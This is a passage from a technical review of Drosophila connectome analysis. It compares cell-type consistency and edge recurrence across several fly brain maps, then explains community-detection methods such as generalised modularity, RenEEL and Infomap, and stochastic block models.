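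Schlegel and colleagues also tested FlyWire's own list of cell types. Of its 8,453 types, 4,581 were new, mostly from regions that the hemibrain doesn't cover. Many of them came from clustering the left and right hemispheres of the one FlyWire brain. For the test, the team took 25 developmental groups of neurons that the hemibrain contains whole and clustered them again with the hemibrain as a third hemisphere. About 70% of the new types were unchanged or had only a simple split or merger, or 84% if one ignores cases where a single neuron changed cluster. Two hemispheres are therefore much better than one, but they come from the same animal and can share its peculiarities. The team recommends using at least three hemispheres.

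### The male fly and BANC

The male CNS map includes another whole brain in which researchers could look for the FlyWire types. In the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) matched 97.5% of the neurons in the male CNS to a type in FlyWire, the hemibrain or an earlier map of a male nerve cord. They also revised the types of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. They contrast this with the earlier comparison, in which over 44% of hemibrain types needed revision, and conclude that definitions of cell types are converging.

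The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts neurons and the other counts types. More than half of FlyWire's neurons are in the optic lobes, where most belong to a few large, well-known types, so revising many small types in the central brain would barely change the percentage based on neurons. The matching rate also depends partly on the method. The team typed most of the male's neurons by looking for their counterparts in earlier maps, which produces more matches than drawing up a new list and comparing the two afterwards.

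The optic lobe comes closer to an independent test, because Nern and colleagues typed the male's right lobe from scratch and Matsliah and colleagues typed the female's. Berg and colleagues compared the two sexes and found close agreement in both the types and the number of neurons per type. Of 249 types that lie within the optic lobe, three exist in only one sex and one differs in form between the sexes. Three of Nern and colleagues' types had no good match in the male's left lobe. They also seem to be absent from other flies, and may just be neurons that developed abnormally.

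In their published paper, Berg and colleagues list 8,069 cell types across the whole brain that are the same in both sexes and 138 that are recognisably the same type but differ between males and females. Another 289 exist only in males and 71 only in females. They called a type sex-specific only if it appeared on both sides of the brain in one sex and had no probable match in the other.

The comparison includes only one male brain and two female ones, so a "male-specific" type could be a peculiarity of one male. Gene expression makes this unlikely for most of these types. Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, control much of the difference between male and female nervous systems. Berg and colleagues compared the neurons with microscope images of cells that express these genes. They estimated that 89% of male-specific neurons in the central brain express at least one of the two, compared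 with 6.4% of neurons that look the same in both sexes. This evidence doesn't depend on the wiring, and accidents of development probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

Neurons of one type can also have different partners in the two sexes. MRC LMB reports that just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are sex-specific or differ in form, but 12% are wired differently. In females the figures are under 3% and 4%. For example, vpoEN, a type that responds to courtship song, looks much the same in both sexes. In females it connects to the neurons that open the vaginal plate for mating. Males lack those neurons, and their vpoEN neurons connect strongly to a male-specific type, P1_6a, instead. About half of vpoEN's output in each sex goes to types that are sex-specific or differ between the sexes, so an analyst who looked only at its outputs might well have assigned it to two types.

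BANC is a weaker test of the list because its team took most of the labels from earlier maps. The team matched 93.1% of neurons in the central brain and nerve cord to an existing type, which mainly shows how many neurons have a recognisable counterpart. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* attributes the missing matches to genetic differences, chance events in development and gaps in the data.

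BANC is more informative about connections. Although only 18% of its detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, its normalised synapse counts between pairs of cell types agree closely with those in other maps.

### Which connections recur

For merging neurons into types to be useful, the connections between types should recur from fly to fly, as well as the types themselves. Schlegel and colleagues examined 572,980 edges between matched types, including those with a single synapse. They found that 53% of the edges in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire. The overlap between the two halves of the FlyWire brain was only slightly higher, with about 60% of the edges on one side also present on the other. Differences between individual flies therefore don't explain a large part of the mismatch.

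Most of the missing edges are weak. An edge with one synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere and a 16% chance of appearing in both. An edge with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. These stronger edges make up 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses.

A fixed number of synapses means less for a neuron with thousands of inputs than for one with a few hundred, so the team also expressed each edge as a share of the target type's total input. Edges that supply at least 0.9% of that input recur more than 90% of the time. About 7% of edges pass this threshold, and they contain 54% of the synapses. Edges recur 99% of the time once they have about 31 synapses or supply about 2.6% of the input.

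These are averages, and individual edges can be exceptions. The neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from PLP146 on the right side of the FlyWire brain and none on the left or in the hemibrain. The averages also cover only the 2,954 types that the team had matched and judged suitable for comparison. The connections of unmatched types may well be less stable.

Berg and colleagues repeated the test between the sexes. For cell types that look the same in both, an edge in the male needs more than 10 synapses to have a 90% chance of appearing in the female. An edge in the female needs more than 7 to have the same chance of appearing in the male, probably because the male map has more synapses overall. About 80% of edges fall below these thresholds, but the rest hold roughly 90% of the synapses. The rule of about ten synapses therefore also held in a new animal of the other sex.

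An edge that recurs can still differ in strength. Edges with 30 synapses in the hemibrain have 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of them have fewer than 13, and one in twenty has only one or two. Within FlyWire, a quarter of the edges with 30 synapses on one side of the brain have 21 or fewer on the other.

### How much of the variation is measurement error

Some of this variation comes from errors in the reconstruction. To estimate how much, Schlegel and colleagues simulated those errors in FlyWire. They first scaled up the synapse counts for connections on the left side to what a complete map might show. In one part of the mushroom body, for example, only 52.5% of receiving sites belonged to a finished neuron, so they multiplied the counts there by about 1.9. They then removed synapses at random to imitate incomplete tracing, and added and deleted others at the detection software's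 known error rates. They repeated this 500 times to get a range of differences that errors alone could produce between two identical hemispheres.

About 65% of the differences between the left and right sides fell within that range, as did close to 100% of those for the weakest edges. For instance, errors alone could explain why one edge has 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right. The team advises against interpreting differences of 30% or less. The remaining differences are larger than the simulated errors, so they probably include real biological variation.

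Different groups often use different software, which further complicates comparisons between flies. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, studied the circuit that tracks the fly's heading, using maps of four flies and alternative reconstructions of some of them. Their distance measure compares how connection strength varies with the angle between neurons' positions in the circuit. Switching FlyWire to a different synapse detector shifted its wiring by a distance of 0.084 to 0.090, while distances between flies ranged from 0.108 to 0.212.

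So changing the detection software on one fly's data altered the wiring map about 80% as much as switching between the two most similar flies. On other distance measures, the figure ranged from 56% to 115%. The comparison covers only one small circuit, and one of the two detectors is an older model. Still, it suggests that some of the apparent differences between flies are errors in the maps, and that the true wiring is probably more consistent than the recurrence figures imply.

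### Different numbers of cells, similar totals

Kenyon cells are the main neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours. FlyWire has 2,597 of them on the right and 2,580 on the left, about a third more per hemisphere than the hemibrain's 1,917, whereas most cell types differ by only a few percent. Most of the extra Kenyon cells belong to one type, KCg-m, which is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire. Schlegel and colleagues suggest diet as a possible cause, since a lack of protein in the larval stage can increase the number of these cells.

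Despite this, KCg-m's share of the circuit hardly changes. In all three hemispheres, it makes 32% of the Kenyon cells' output synapses and receives 45% of their input synapses. It also receives about 55% of the synapses that olfactory projection neurons make onto Kenyon cells. Because more cells share the same total input, each one receives less. A KCg-m neuron in FlyWire gets input from fewer than six types of projection neuron on average, compared with almost nine in the hemibrain. Each neuron also receives correspondingly less inhibition, so the balance between excitation and inhibition stays roughly constant.

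This may be useful to the fly, because in a simple model of the circuit, a brain with more KCg-m cells best separates the responses to different odours when each cell has fewer inputs. However, the comparison rests on two flies, and earlier experiments that genetically increased the number of Kenyon cells found changes in the opposite direction. Schlegel and colleagues also had to use shares instead of raw counts, because the hemibrain map has more than twice as many input synapses in this region, probably for technical reasons.

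Kenyon cells are a good argument for comparing brains by cell type. FlyWire has about 670 more of them per hemisphere than the hemibrain, so the neurons cannot all be matched one to one. The cells that do have a counterpart receive different inputs in the two brains, but the brains look nearly the same when compared by type.

### Compressing the whole brain

Merging FlyWire's 131,811 typed neurons into 8,453 nodes shrinks the adjacency matrix from about 17.4 billion entries to 71 million, a factor of more than 240. Most of this reduction comes from the optic lobes, where Matsliah and colleagues' 227 types have about 170 neurons each. In the central brain, many types have one neuron per hemisphere, and merging each left-right pair only halves the number of nodes.

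The merger also loses different information in different regions. For Kenyon cells, it loses which projection neurons each cell receives input from. Those connections are largely random and vary from fly to fly, so little of the lost detail would have applied to another brain. For the columns of the optic lobe, it loses each neuron's place in the visual field, which is orderly and matters for vision. Schlegel and colleagues accept that some models need to keep the individual neurons.

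Development may use a similar compression. The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it might specify cell types and the strong connections between them, and leave the weak ones largely to chance. That would explain why strong connections between types recur across flies much more reliably than weak ones, although comparing finished brains cannot show how the wiring was specified.

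## What do community-detection algorithms find in the fly brain?

Community detection searches for parts of the brain that mostly exchange signals within themselves. A type-to-type matrix lists which kinds of neuron connect to which, but does not directly show whether such parts exist. *Hierarchical Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome* (Kunin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed search in the adult fly. It covers 21,733 neurons of the hemibrain and ignores the direction of connections. If neuron A makes 30 synapses onto B and B makes 2 onto A, the graph has one edge of weight 32. The algorithm received 2,872,500 such edges and no information about the neurons' shapes, positions or types.

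### Why modularity misses small communities

Modularity alone would have given Kunin and colleagues only a coarse picture, because it tends to merge small communities in a large network. Guo, Singh and Bassler (2020), in *Resolution limit revisited*, explain this problem with cliques, which are groups of nodes that all connect to one another. Suppose a network consists of cliques of five neurons arranged in a ring, and a single connection joins each clique to the next. Most people would call each clique a community. Modularity sometimes favours merging them, because merging two groups raises the score whenever

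$$m_{12} > \frac{K_1 K_2}{2m}$$

Here $m_{12}$ is the weight of the edges between the two groups, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the groups' total degrees, and *m* is the network's total edge weight, as before. The right-hand side is the weight expected between the groups by chance.

Each clique has 10 internal connections and two external ones, so its total degree is 22 and the right-hand side is 242/*m*. A ring of 20 cliques has 220 connections, so the threshold is 1.1, and the single connection between neighbours is not enough to justify merging them. A ring of 30 cliques has 330 connections, so the threshold falls to about 0.73. Merging neighbours in pairs then gives a higher score, although the cliques themselves have not changed.

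The hemibrain graph contains about 10 million synapses. Two groups with a total degree of 1,000 synapses each would share about 0.05 synapses by chance, so merging them scores higher than keeping them apart if even one synapse connects them.

### Generalised modularity density

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each community's contribution by a power of its internal density:

$$Q_g=\sum_{C}\rho_C^{\,\chi}\left[\frac{m_C}{m}-\left(\frac{K_C}{2m}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad \rho_C=\frac{m_C}{n_C(n_C-1)/2}$$

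For a community *C*, $m_C$ is the weight of its internal edges, $K_C$ is its total degree and $n_C$ is its number of neurons. The density $\rho_C$ is the average weight per pair of neurons in the community. The analyst chooses the exponent χ. At χ = 0 the density has no effect, so the score is ordinary modularity. Higher values of χ favour smaller, denser communities.

In the ring of 30 cliques, a single clique has a density of 1. A merged pair has 21 of its 45 possible connections, a density of about 0.47. At χ = 0, merging the cliques in pairs scores 0.888, higher than the 0.876 for keeping them separate. At χ = 1, the score for merged pairs drops to about 0.41, while the score for separate cliques stays at 0.876.

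The exponent χ effectively sets how many connections two groups need before they count as one community. By Guo and colleagues' formula, two cliques of equal size in a very large network merge at χ = 1 only if at least 41% of the possible connections between them exist, while at χ = 0 almost any connection is enough.

Guo and colleagues do not think any single value of χ is best. They built a test network of 625 nodes with small groups nested inside larger ones. As they raised χ, the algorithm returned 5 communities, then 25, then 125, each correct for one level of the network. They recommend choosing χ to match known groups in the network or in similar ones, and suggest χ = 1 as a default if no groups are known.

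### Searching for the best partition

A network of this size has far too many possible partitions to check them all. Kunin and colleagues used RenEEL (Reduced Network Extremal Ensemble Learning), a method that Guo, Singh and Bassler (2019) introduced in *Reduced network extremal ensemble learning (RenEEL) scheme for community detection*. It works as follows:

1. A fast, partly random algorithm produces a collection of candidate partitions, typically 100.
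2. RenEEL finds the groups of neurons that every candidate puts together and collapses each group into one node.
3. The fast algorithm partitions this smaller network. If the result is new and scores higher than the worst candidate, it replaces that candidate. If not, RenEEL deletes the worst candidate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until only one candidate is left.

RenEEL saves time by working only on the cases where the candidate partitions disagree. In a network of 1,133 email users, the first round of collapsing left 446 nodes, and after about 300 rounds 10 remained. RenEEL never splits a group that it has collapsed, so it can't correct a mistake that all the candidates share. The final partition is usually very good, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

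### From 8 communities to 4,421

Kunin and colleagues ran RenEEL on the hemibrain at seven values of χ.

| χ | Communities | Mean neurons per community | Mean synapses per pair of neurons in a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2,716.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 699.5 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 277.4 | 2.70 |
| 0.25 | 440 | 66.9 | 8.16 |
| 0.5 | 1,485 | 16.1 | 23.52 |
| 0.75 | 3,076 | 7.5 | 27.62 |
| 1.0 | 4,421 | 5.1 | 30.35 |

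The mean community sizes exclude communities with a single neuron, which is why the mean can be almost 700 neurons for 68 communities in a network of 21,733. More than half of the 68 must contain only one neuron.

At the finest setting, there are about as many communities as there are cell types in Scheffer and colleagues' grouping, so scale alone can't explain any difference between the two groupings at that setting.

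The small communities mostly fit inside the large ones, although the method doesn't require this. On average, at least 85% of a community found at a higher χ lies within one of the original eight. Some communities overlap more than one of the eight. For example, the largest community at χ = 0.05 has 4,345 neurons, of which 87.3% come from one of the eight and 11.3% from another.

### The eight large communities

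| Community | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | Most of the lower (ventral) brain regions and of the optic lobe within the imaged block |
| 2 | Fan-shaped body |
| 3 | Inner parts of the superior neuropils, on both sides |
| 4 | Antennal lobe, lateral horn and outer part of the superior neuropils, on the right |
| 5 | Mushroom body |
| 7 | Anterior visual pathway, ellipsoid body and most of the protocerebral bridge |
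| 8 | 88 neurons of the lobula plate |

Several of the communities match structures that anatomists already recognised. The mushroom body forms one community and the fan-shaped body forms another. The fan-shaped body community has 2,391 neurons, 97% of which have synapses in the fan-shaped body. Those neurons make up 90% of all hemibrain neurons with synapses there. Community 7 follows a pathway that carries information about polarised light from the optic lobe to the ellipsoid body, part of the fly's compass. The pathway spans nearly the whole width of the imaged block, so the algorithm did not just group neurons that lie close together.

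Community 8 is less convincing because its neurons lie at the edge of the hemibrain, where the imaging cut many of them off. Kunin and colleagues kept it to mark the part of the lobula plate that the map includes.

Kunin and colleagues' main new proposal is a way to divide the superior neuropils, regions at the top of the brain with few visible internal boundaries. Anatomists divide these regions by position, whereas the communities divide them by pathway. The outer part is in a community with the antennal lobe and lateral horn, which process smells. The inner parts on the left and right form their own community, which is a route between the fan-shaped body and the mushroom body. This division could guide experiments, but they did not test whether the two communities have different functions.

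### Layers of the fan-shaped body

The fan-shaped body is a good test of the finer settings because anatomists had already divided it into layers. The hemibrain's annotations list nine, though other studies give different numbers. At χ = 0.1, the fan-shaped body community split into four communities, roughly corresponding to layer 1, layer 2, layers 3 to 6 and layers 7 to 9. At χ = 0.5, the communities formed seven bands, with layers 4 and 5 combined and layers 7 and 8 combined.

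The upper and lower halves separated early, which may reflect a difference in function, since earlier experiments had linked the lower layers to navigation and the upper ones to arousal. At the finer settings, each layer contains a mixture of several communities that lie mostly within it.

At χ = 0.05, the visual pathway (community 7) also split into two stages. The first contains the inputs from the optic lobe and connects very weakly to the fan-shaped body. The second contains the ellipsoid body and the protocerebral bridge, and connects strongly to the fan-shaped body.

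### Reading communities with cell-type labels

Anatomy is little help in interpreting thousands of communities with a few neurons each. Kunin and colleagues therefore compared the communities with the hemibrain's cell types, using two measures. The first, heterogeneity, is the Shannon entropy of the types in a community *C*:

$$\text{Het}(C)=-\sum_{T}\frac{n_{C\cap T}}{n_C}\log_2\frac{n_{C\cap T}}{n_C}$$

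Here $n_{C\cap T}$ is the number of neurons of type *T* in the community. Heterogeneity is 0 bits if all the neurons are of one type, and $\log_2 k$ bits if *k* types are equally common. The second measure, completeness, is the share of each type that the community contains, averaged over the types in proportion to their numbers in the community:

$$\text{Com}(C)=\sum_{T}\frac{n_{C\cap T}}{n_C}\cdot\frac{n_{C\cap T}}{n_T}$$

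Here, $n_T$ is the number of neurons of type *T* in the whole network. Completeness is 1 if the community contains every neuron of every type found in it.

In the earlier example of columns containing one P, one Q, one R and one S, each column is a community with four equally common types, so its heterogeneity is 2 bits. With two columns, each community has half the neurons of each type, so its completeness is 0.5. With 800 columns, completeness falls to 1/800, while heterogeneity stays at 2 bits.

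In the hemibrain, the eight large communities had an average completeness of 0.8, partly because they are so large. A single community containing the whole brain would score 1. At every finer setting, the average was about 0.4. Excluding communities of fewer than 10 neurons raised it to between 0.5 and 0.7, and communities of at least 100 neurons averaged 0.8 to 0.9. Small communities therefore often divide types that large ones would usually keep together. A type with only one neuron in the data always counts as complete, so an average of 0.4 suggests that the algorithm divided many of the larger types heavily.

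Kunin and colleagues also shuffled the type labels among the neurons 100 times. The larger communities contained significantly fewer types with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, which shows that communities and types are related. But neurons of one type usually lie in the same region and connect to the same parts of the brain, so almost any sensible division of the wiring would pass this test. A stricter test would shuffle labels only among neurons in the same region.

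The two measures together separate several kinds of community:

- **High heterogeneity and high completeness:** the community contains nearly all the neurons of several types, and may be a whole circuit.
- **Low heterogeneity and high completeness:** the community is close to being a single cell type. Ring neurons in the ellipsoid body are the clearest example, because many of them connect to all the others of their own type. At the finest setting, some communities consist of just one or two types of ring neuron.
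- **Low heterogeneity and low completeness:** the community contains a small part of one or a few types. It may be a subtype, or one copy of a circuit that the brain repeats.

Only the shuffled data produced communities with many types but a small share of each.

### Communities that are copies of one circuit

To find repeated circuits, Kunin and colleagues followed each cell type as χ increased. They calculated the chance that two neurons drawn at random from the type fall in the same community, and the average share of its neurons' communities that the type makes up. In a repeated circuit, the chance falls while the share barely changes. For example, if 800 columns start as one community and then separate, the chance that two Q neurons share a community drops from 1 to 1/800, but Q still makes up a quarter of every community.

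This search drew attention to two types in the fan-shaped body, PFG and hΔK. Each PFG neuron connects one compartment of the protocerebral bridge to one column of the fan-shaped body. Each hΔK neuron links two columns on opposite sides of the fan-shaped body. At χ = 0.5, a single community contained 31 hΔK neurons, 18 PFG neurons and 14 neurons of four other types. These are all the neurons of those six types in the hemibrain, so the community's completeness is 1. Its heterogeneity is about 1.9 bits.

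At higher settings, this community broke up into small ones that lie side by side across the middle layers of the fan-shaped body. At χ = 1, each had one or two PFG neurons and at most three hΔK neurons per PFG neuron. The connections between PFG and hΔK neurons are strong, while those within each type are sparse and weak, so an algorithm that groups densely connected neurons puts a PFG neuron with its hΔK partners and separates it from other PFG neurons. A community with one PFG neuron and two hΔK neurons therefore has a completeness of only about 0.06, but this low score does not mean the grouping is poor.

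One of the small communities also contained two ExR3 neurons and two FB6A neurons. These four have strong connections in both directions with all the PFG and hΔK neurons, including those in the other communities. The type-to-type graph shows this relationship easily, but a partition cannot represent a neuron that serves every copy of a circuit, because it has to put each neuron in exactly one community.

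Anatomists had already described the circuit formed by PFG, hΔK and ExR3 and suggested that it helps to regulate sleep. The algorithm recovered this circuit without supervision, and its results suggest that two more types, FB6D and FB6M, may take part.

The second example is in the anterior visual pathway, where MC61 neurons carry visual information from the medulla into the central brain. There they contact TuBu neurons, which pass the information on to the ring neurons of the ellipsoid body. At χ = 0.75, Kunin and colleagues selected the communities in which at least 80% of the neurons were MC61. These contained 293 neurons, including 258 of the hemibrain's 346 MC61 neurons. A typical community has many MC61 neurons and one or two TuBu neurons, each of which receives input from every MC61 neuron in the community.

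Together, these communities form a pattern of tiles in a part of the brain called the anterior optic tubercle. The tiles probably correspond to different positions in the medulla, and so to different parts of the visual field. Kunin and colleagues could not check this because the hemibrain does not include the medulla.

In both examples, each community is one copy of a circuit, and the cell types are its parts. Kunin and colleagues needed the type labels to recognise the copies. They acknowledge that a single community of three neurons could be random noise, but they trust these small communities because the same types appear in them repeatedly.

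### Infomap and the direction of flow

Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024), in *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome*, used a different definition of a community. They took 32,272 neurons from the central brain in FlyWire and kept 849,981 edges with at least five synapses. They preserved the direction of each edge but not its weight, so a connection with 5 synapses counted as much as one with 500.

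The Infomap algorithm divides neurons into modules based on the route of an imaginary walker that moves from neuron to neuron along randomly chosen outgoing connections. To record the route, we could give each of the 32,272 neurons a unique code word, but many of the words would be long. If we divide the neurons into modules, different modules can use the same short words, much as different towns can each have a Station Road. However, the record then needs an extra word whenever the walker enters or leaves a module, so a division shortens the record only if the walker tends to stay in a module for a while. Infomap searches for the division that gives the shortest record, which also determines the number of modules.

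Infomap and modularity can group the same neurons differently. Suppose group A makes many connections onto group B, but B makes none back. Undirected modularity counts all these connections in favour of merging the two groups. Merging them does less to shorten Infomap's description of a random walk, because a walker that goes from A to B can't return directly. Infomap's modules are therefore groups in which signals could circulate.

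Infomap found 67 modules of very different sizes. Grindrod and colleagues studied the 21 in which the walker spends more than 1% of its time. These contain about 90% of the neurons and average nearly 1,400 neurons each, so they are much closer in size to Kunin and colleagues' eight large communities than to cell types. Many extend across large parts of the brain. When Grindrod and colleagues instead divided the neurons into 21 groups by position alone, the two divisions had a similarity of 0.35, on a scale where 0 is expected by chance and 1 means identical.

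The modules are highly symmetrical. Grindrod and colleagues reflected each one across the brain's midline and looked for the module whose neurons had the most similar positions. For 15 of the 21 modules, the closest match was the module itself. The other six formed three left-right pairs, and the two members of each pair had nearly identical patterns of connections to the other modules.

The team then ranked the modules by the direction of the edges between them. Some modules mainly send signals to others, and some mainly receive them. This order was stronger than in networks with randomised edge directions. The two modules in each left-right pair had nearly the same rank.

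The symmetry is a useful check because Infomap's input did not include which side of the brain each neuron was on. It is weaker evidence than finding the same modules in separate analyses of each hemisphere would be, since most modules include neurons from both sides. Grindrod and colleagues did not compare their modules with cell types, though they suggest comparing them with biological characteristics in future work.

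### Direction, resolution and validation

Ignoring direction is a serious simplification for a brain, as the P–Q–R–S chain showed. Kunin and colleagues reply that an undirected graph gives a deliberately broad first view of the communities, and that directions inside them can be examined afterwards, as they themselves did for PFG and hΔK. They add that a directed method would need an algorithm as efficient as RenEEL. This difficulty seems practical, since Guo and colleagues say their score is straightforward to extend to directed networks.

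Infomap already handles directed graphs of this size. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* (Cheong and colleagues, 2026) also used it on the directed wiring of the male nerve cord. *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration*, a study of a single neuron's inputs, again applied RenEEL to an undirected graph.

Choosing a resolution is harder. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, a study of the nematode worm, warns that the boundaries between communities vary with the algorithm and with an "unavoidable arbitrary threshold parameter". In Guo and colleagues' artificial network, the number of communities stayed at 5, 25 or 125 over wide ranges of χ, a sign that these levels are real features of the network. Kunin and colleagues used seven settings, and the number of communities rose at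 every step, from 8 to 4,421. Seven settings are too few to rule out similar plateaus, but the published numbers give no reason to prefer one scale for the whole brain.

Kunin and colleagues treat the choice of scale as an advantage. They found the repeated circuits, which no single partition would have shown, by watching communities break up across several values of χ. This is a good argument for exploring the data at many scales, but someone who needs one list of units for a model or an experiment still has to choose a value of χ.

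The third objection is that when communities are checked against known anatomy, a match counts as a success and a mismatch can count as a discovery. Kunin and colleagues partly address this by first testing the method on the mushroom body of a fly larva, whose 365 neurons other researchers had already studied closely. At χ = 0, RenEEL separated the left and right sides and also found a group of 34 neurons connecting to both and two very small groups. At higher values of χ, each side divided into a community containing the projection neurons, which bring in sensory signals, and another containing the mushroom body's input and output neurons. The Kenyon cells were split between these two communities according to the strength of their connections.

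These results show that the method finds sensible divisions, but showing that it explains anything anatomists had missed would still require experiments on new proposals, such as the pathways through the superior neuropils.

To check whether their results were stable, Kunin and colleagues also ran RenEEL 100 times with different random starting points and counted how often each pair of neurons fell in the same community. Pairs that were always or never together outnumbered the rest by orders of magnitude. This measure somewhat overstates stability, because two neurons from unrelated parts of the brain count as consistent if they never share a community. A more informative measure would be the share of pairs that were together in every run, among those that were together in at least one.

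In another check, Kunin and colleagues removed the synapses with the lowest detection confidence. The large communities hardly changed, but the finer settings produced more and smaller communities. They conclude that errors in the map limit their ability to find true communities at small scales. They advise readers to trust the structures they found, but not to assume that a structure does not exist because they did not find it.

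They do not claim that their method is better than others, and they recommend treating the results of different methods as complementary. This is reasonable, since methods that define communities differently will usually give different partitions. But it also means that a disagreement between two methods would not refute either one, and that their agreement would be weak evidence for either.

### Testing communities in a second fly

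No study appears to have run the same community-detection algorithm on two adult fly brains and compared the resulting communities. For cell types, Schlegel and colleagues made a similar comparison by searching FlyWire for 5,235 types from the hemibrain. Rerunning RenEEL on the hemibrain tests the algorithm's consistency, and removing uncertain synapses tests its sensitivity to errors, but neither shows whether another fly would have the same communities.

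The closest evidence concerns the compass and its visual inputs. Kopel (2026), in *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis*, used a random walk that is more likely to follow connections with more synapses, and looked for sets of neurons that the walk rarely leaves. In the male CNS, one such set had 727 neurons from the central complex (which includes the ellipsoid body and the fan-shaped body) and the anterior visual pathway. The walk had about a 12% chance of leaving this set at each step. In FlyWire, using only connections with at least five synapses, the chance of leaving a set of 891 neurons from the same two systems was 7%.

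These sets closely resemble community 7, which Kunin and colleagues found in a third fly with a different method. The match is only approximate, because Kopel compared the sets with community 7 by the kinds of neuron they contain and did not measure their overlap.

The result also depends on the synapse threshold. When Kopel counted every synapse in FlyWire, the most isolated set was seven neurons at the edge of the reconstruction, including four photoreceptors. In the male, with a minimum of five synapses, the most isolated set was 11 neurons in the nerve cord. Most of these 11 send their main output to targets outside the nervous system, which the map doesn't show, so the walker gets trapped among them. A study comparing communities between flies would have to exclude such artefacts first.

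*Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (Kopel, 2026) followed this up with a stricter test, as part of a hypothesis about theories of consciousness. Kopel defined the compass set by a list of cell types and publicly registered the criteria for success before opening the wiring data from BANC, where 595 neurons matched the list. The walker had a 13% chance per step of leaving these neurons, well below the registered limit of 20%, compared with 31% for the mushroom body and 42% for the neurons of the antennal lobe. The set met all the criteria, one of them only narrowly. It would have failed two if each edge had required at least five synapses, possibly because the BANC software misses many of the ring neurons' synapses.

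This is good evidence that one large group of neurons is relatively isolated in several flies. It doesn't show that an algorithm would find the same boundaries in each fly, because Kopel used cell types to define the group in advance. Whether a group counts as a community also depends heavily on the definition. The mushroom body is one of Kunin and colleagues' clearest communities, but Kopel's walker leaves it fairly quickly.

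In the first paper, Kopel also tested how communities relate to cell types by shuffling the connections in the male CNS while keeping the wiring between each pair of types. For example, a connection from a ring neuron to an EPG neuron could move to a different EPG neuron, but not to a neuron of another type. The most isolated set in the shuffled networks had 714 to 716 neurons, compared with 727 in the real one, and was about as hard to leave. When Kopel shuffled the connections without regard to type, the isolation largely disappeared.

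So this large community follows from the wiring between types, and an analyst could probably have predicted it from only the type-to-type matrix and the number of neurons per type. The small MC61–TuBu communities would not be predictable this way, because they depend on which individual neurons connect, and merging neurons by type removes that information. The same shuffle would connect each TuBu neuron to MC61 neurons from all over the tubercle and destroy the tiles.

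A direct test of whether communities recur across flies would need different methods for large and small ones. For large communities, researchers could match neurons between flies by type and measure how much the communities overlap. For small ones, they would have to check whether a second fly has the same kind of circuit in similar numbers, because individual MC61 neurons may have no one-to-one counterparts. They would also need maps made with the same software, because Yad and Nabila found that changing the synapse detector can alter a wiring map almost as much as changing the fly, and small communities are the most sensitive to missing synapses.

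## Do more general grouping methods find cell types or communities?

Modularity and Infomap can only return groups that keep connections or signals inside, so their results can't show whether such groups fit the wiring better than cell types do. The stochastic block model allows a fairer test because it groups neurons by their chances of connecting to each group, whether or not neurons in the same group connect to one another.

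### Stochastic block models

The model consists of an assignment of neurons to groups and a table of connection probabilities. With three groups, the table might look like this:

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| From C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

Group C is a community because its neurons often connect to one another and rarely to anything else. Group A's neurons belong together only because each has a 50% chance of connecting to any given neuron in B and never connects to neurons in A or C.

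An analyst starts with the edges and knows neither the groups nor the probabilities. An algorithm searches for the grouping that makes the observed edges most probable, or equivalently the one that needs the fewest bits to describe them:

$$\text{cost}=-\sum_{r,s}\Big[e_{rs}\log_2 p_{rs}+(n_{rs}-e_{rs})\log_2(1-p_{rs})\Big]$$

Here $n_{rs}$ is the number of possible edges from group *r* to group *s*, $e_{rs}$ is the number that exist, and $p_{rs}=e_{rs}/n_{rs}$. Describing the edges from one group to another takes no bits if all or none of the possible edges exist, and the most bits, one per possible edge, if half of them do.

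If a network contains only groups A and B, with 10 neurons each, and every neuron in A connects to exactly five in B, it has 50 of 380 possible edges. Describing these edges takes about 213 bits if all 20 neurons form one group. Separating A from B reduces this to 100 bits, because only the 100 possible edges from A to B are uncertain. Recording each neuron's group adds 20 bits, so the total is still much lower. The same division has a modularity of −0.5, the lowest score possible.

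Adding groups never makes the fit worse, so practical methods also penalise the number of groups. Without a penalty, the best-fitting model would put every neuron in its own group.

### Spectral embedding

Searching through groupings is slow in a large network. Spectral embedding is a common shortcut, which gives each neuron a position in space so that neurons with similar connections lie close together. Priebe, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Semiparametric spectral modeling of the Drosophila connectome*, use a version for directed graphs:

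1. Start with the adjacency matrix.
2. Approximate the matrix as a sum of a few simple patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each pattern gives every neuron one strength as a sender and another as a receiver.
3. Keep the *d* strongest patterns and use the strengths as coordinates, which gives each neuron 2*d* of them.
4. Fit a set of bell-shaped clouds (a Gaussian mixture) to the points and treat each cloud as a group.

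For groups A and B above, one pattern is enough. If we use the probabilities instead of the actual edges, every neuron in A has a sending strength of about 0.71 and a receiving strength of 0, and every neuron in B has these values reversed. Multiplying a sender's sending strength by a receiver's receiving strength gives the probability of an edge, which from A to B is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. With real edges, the points scatter around these two positions. The neurons in A end up near each other although none of them connect to each other.

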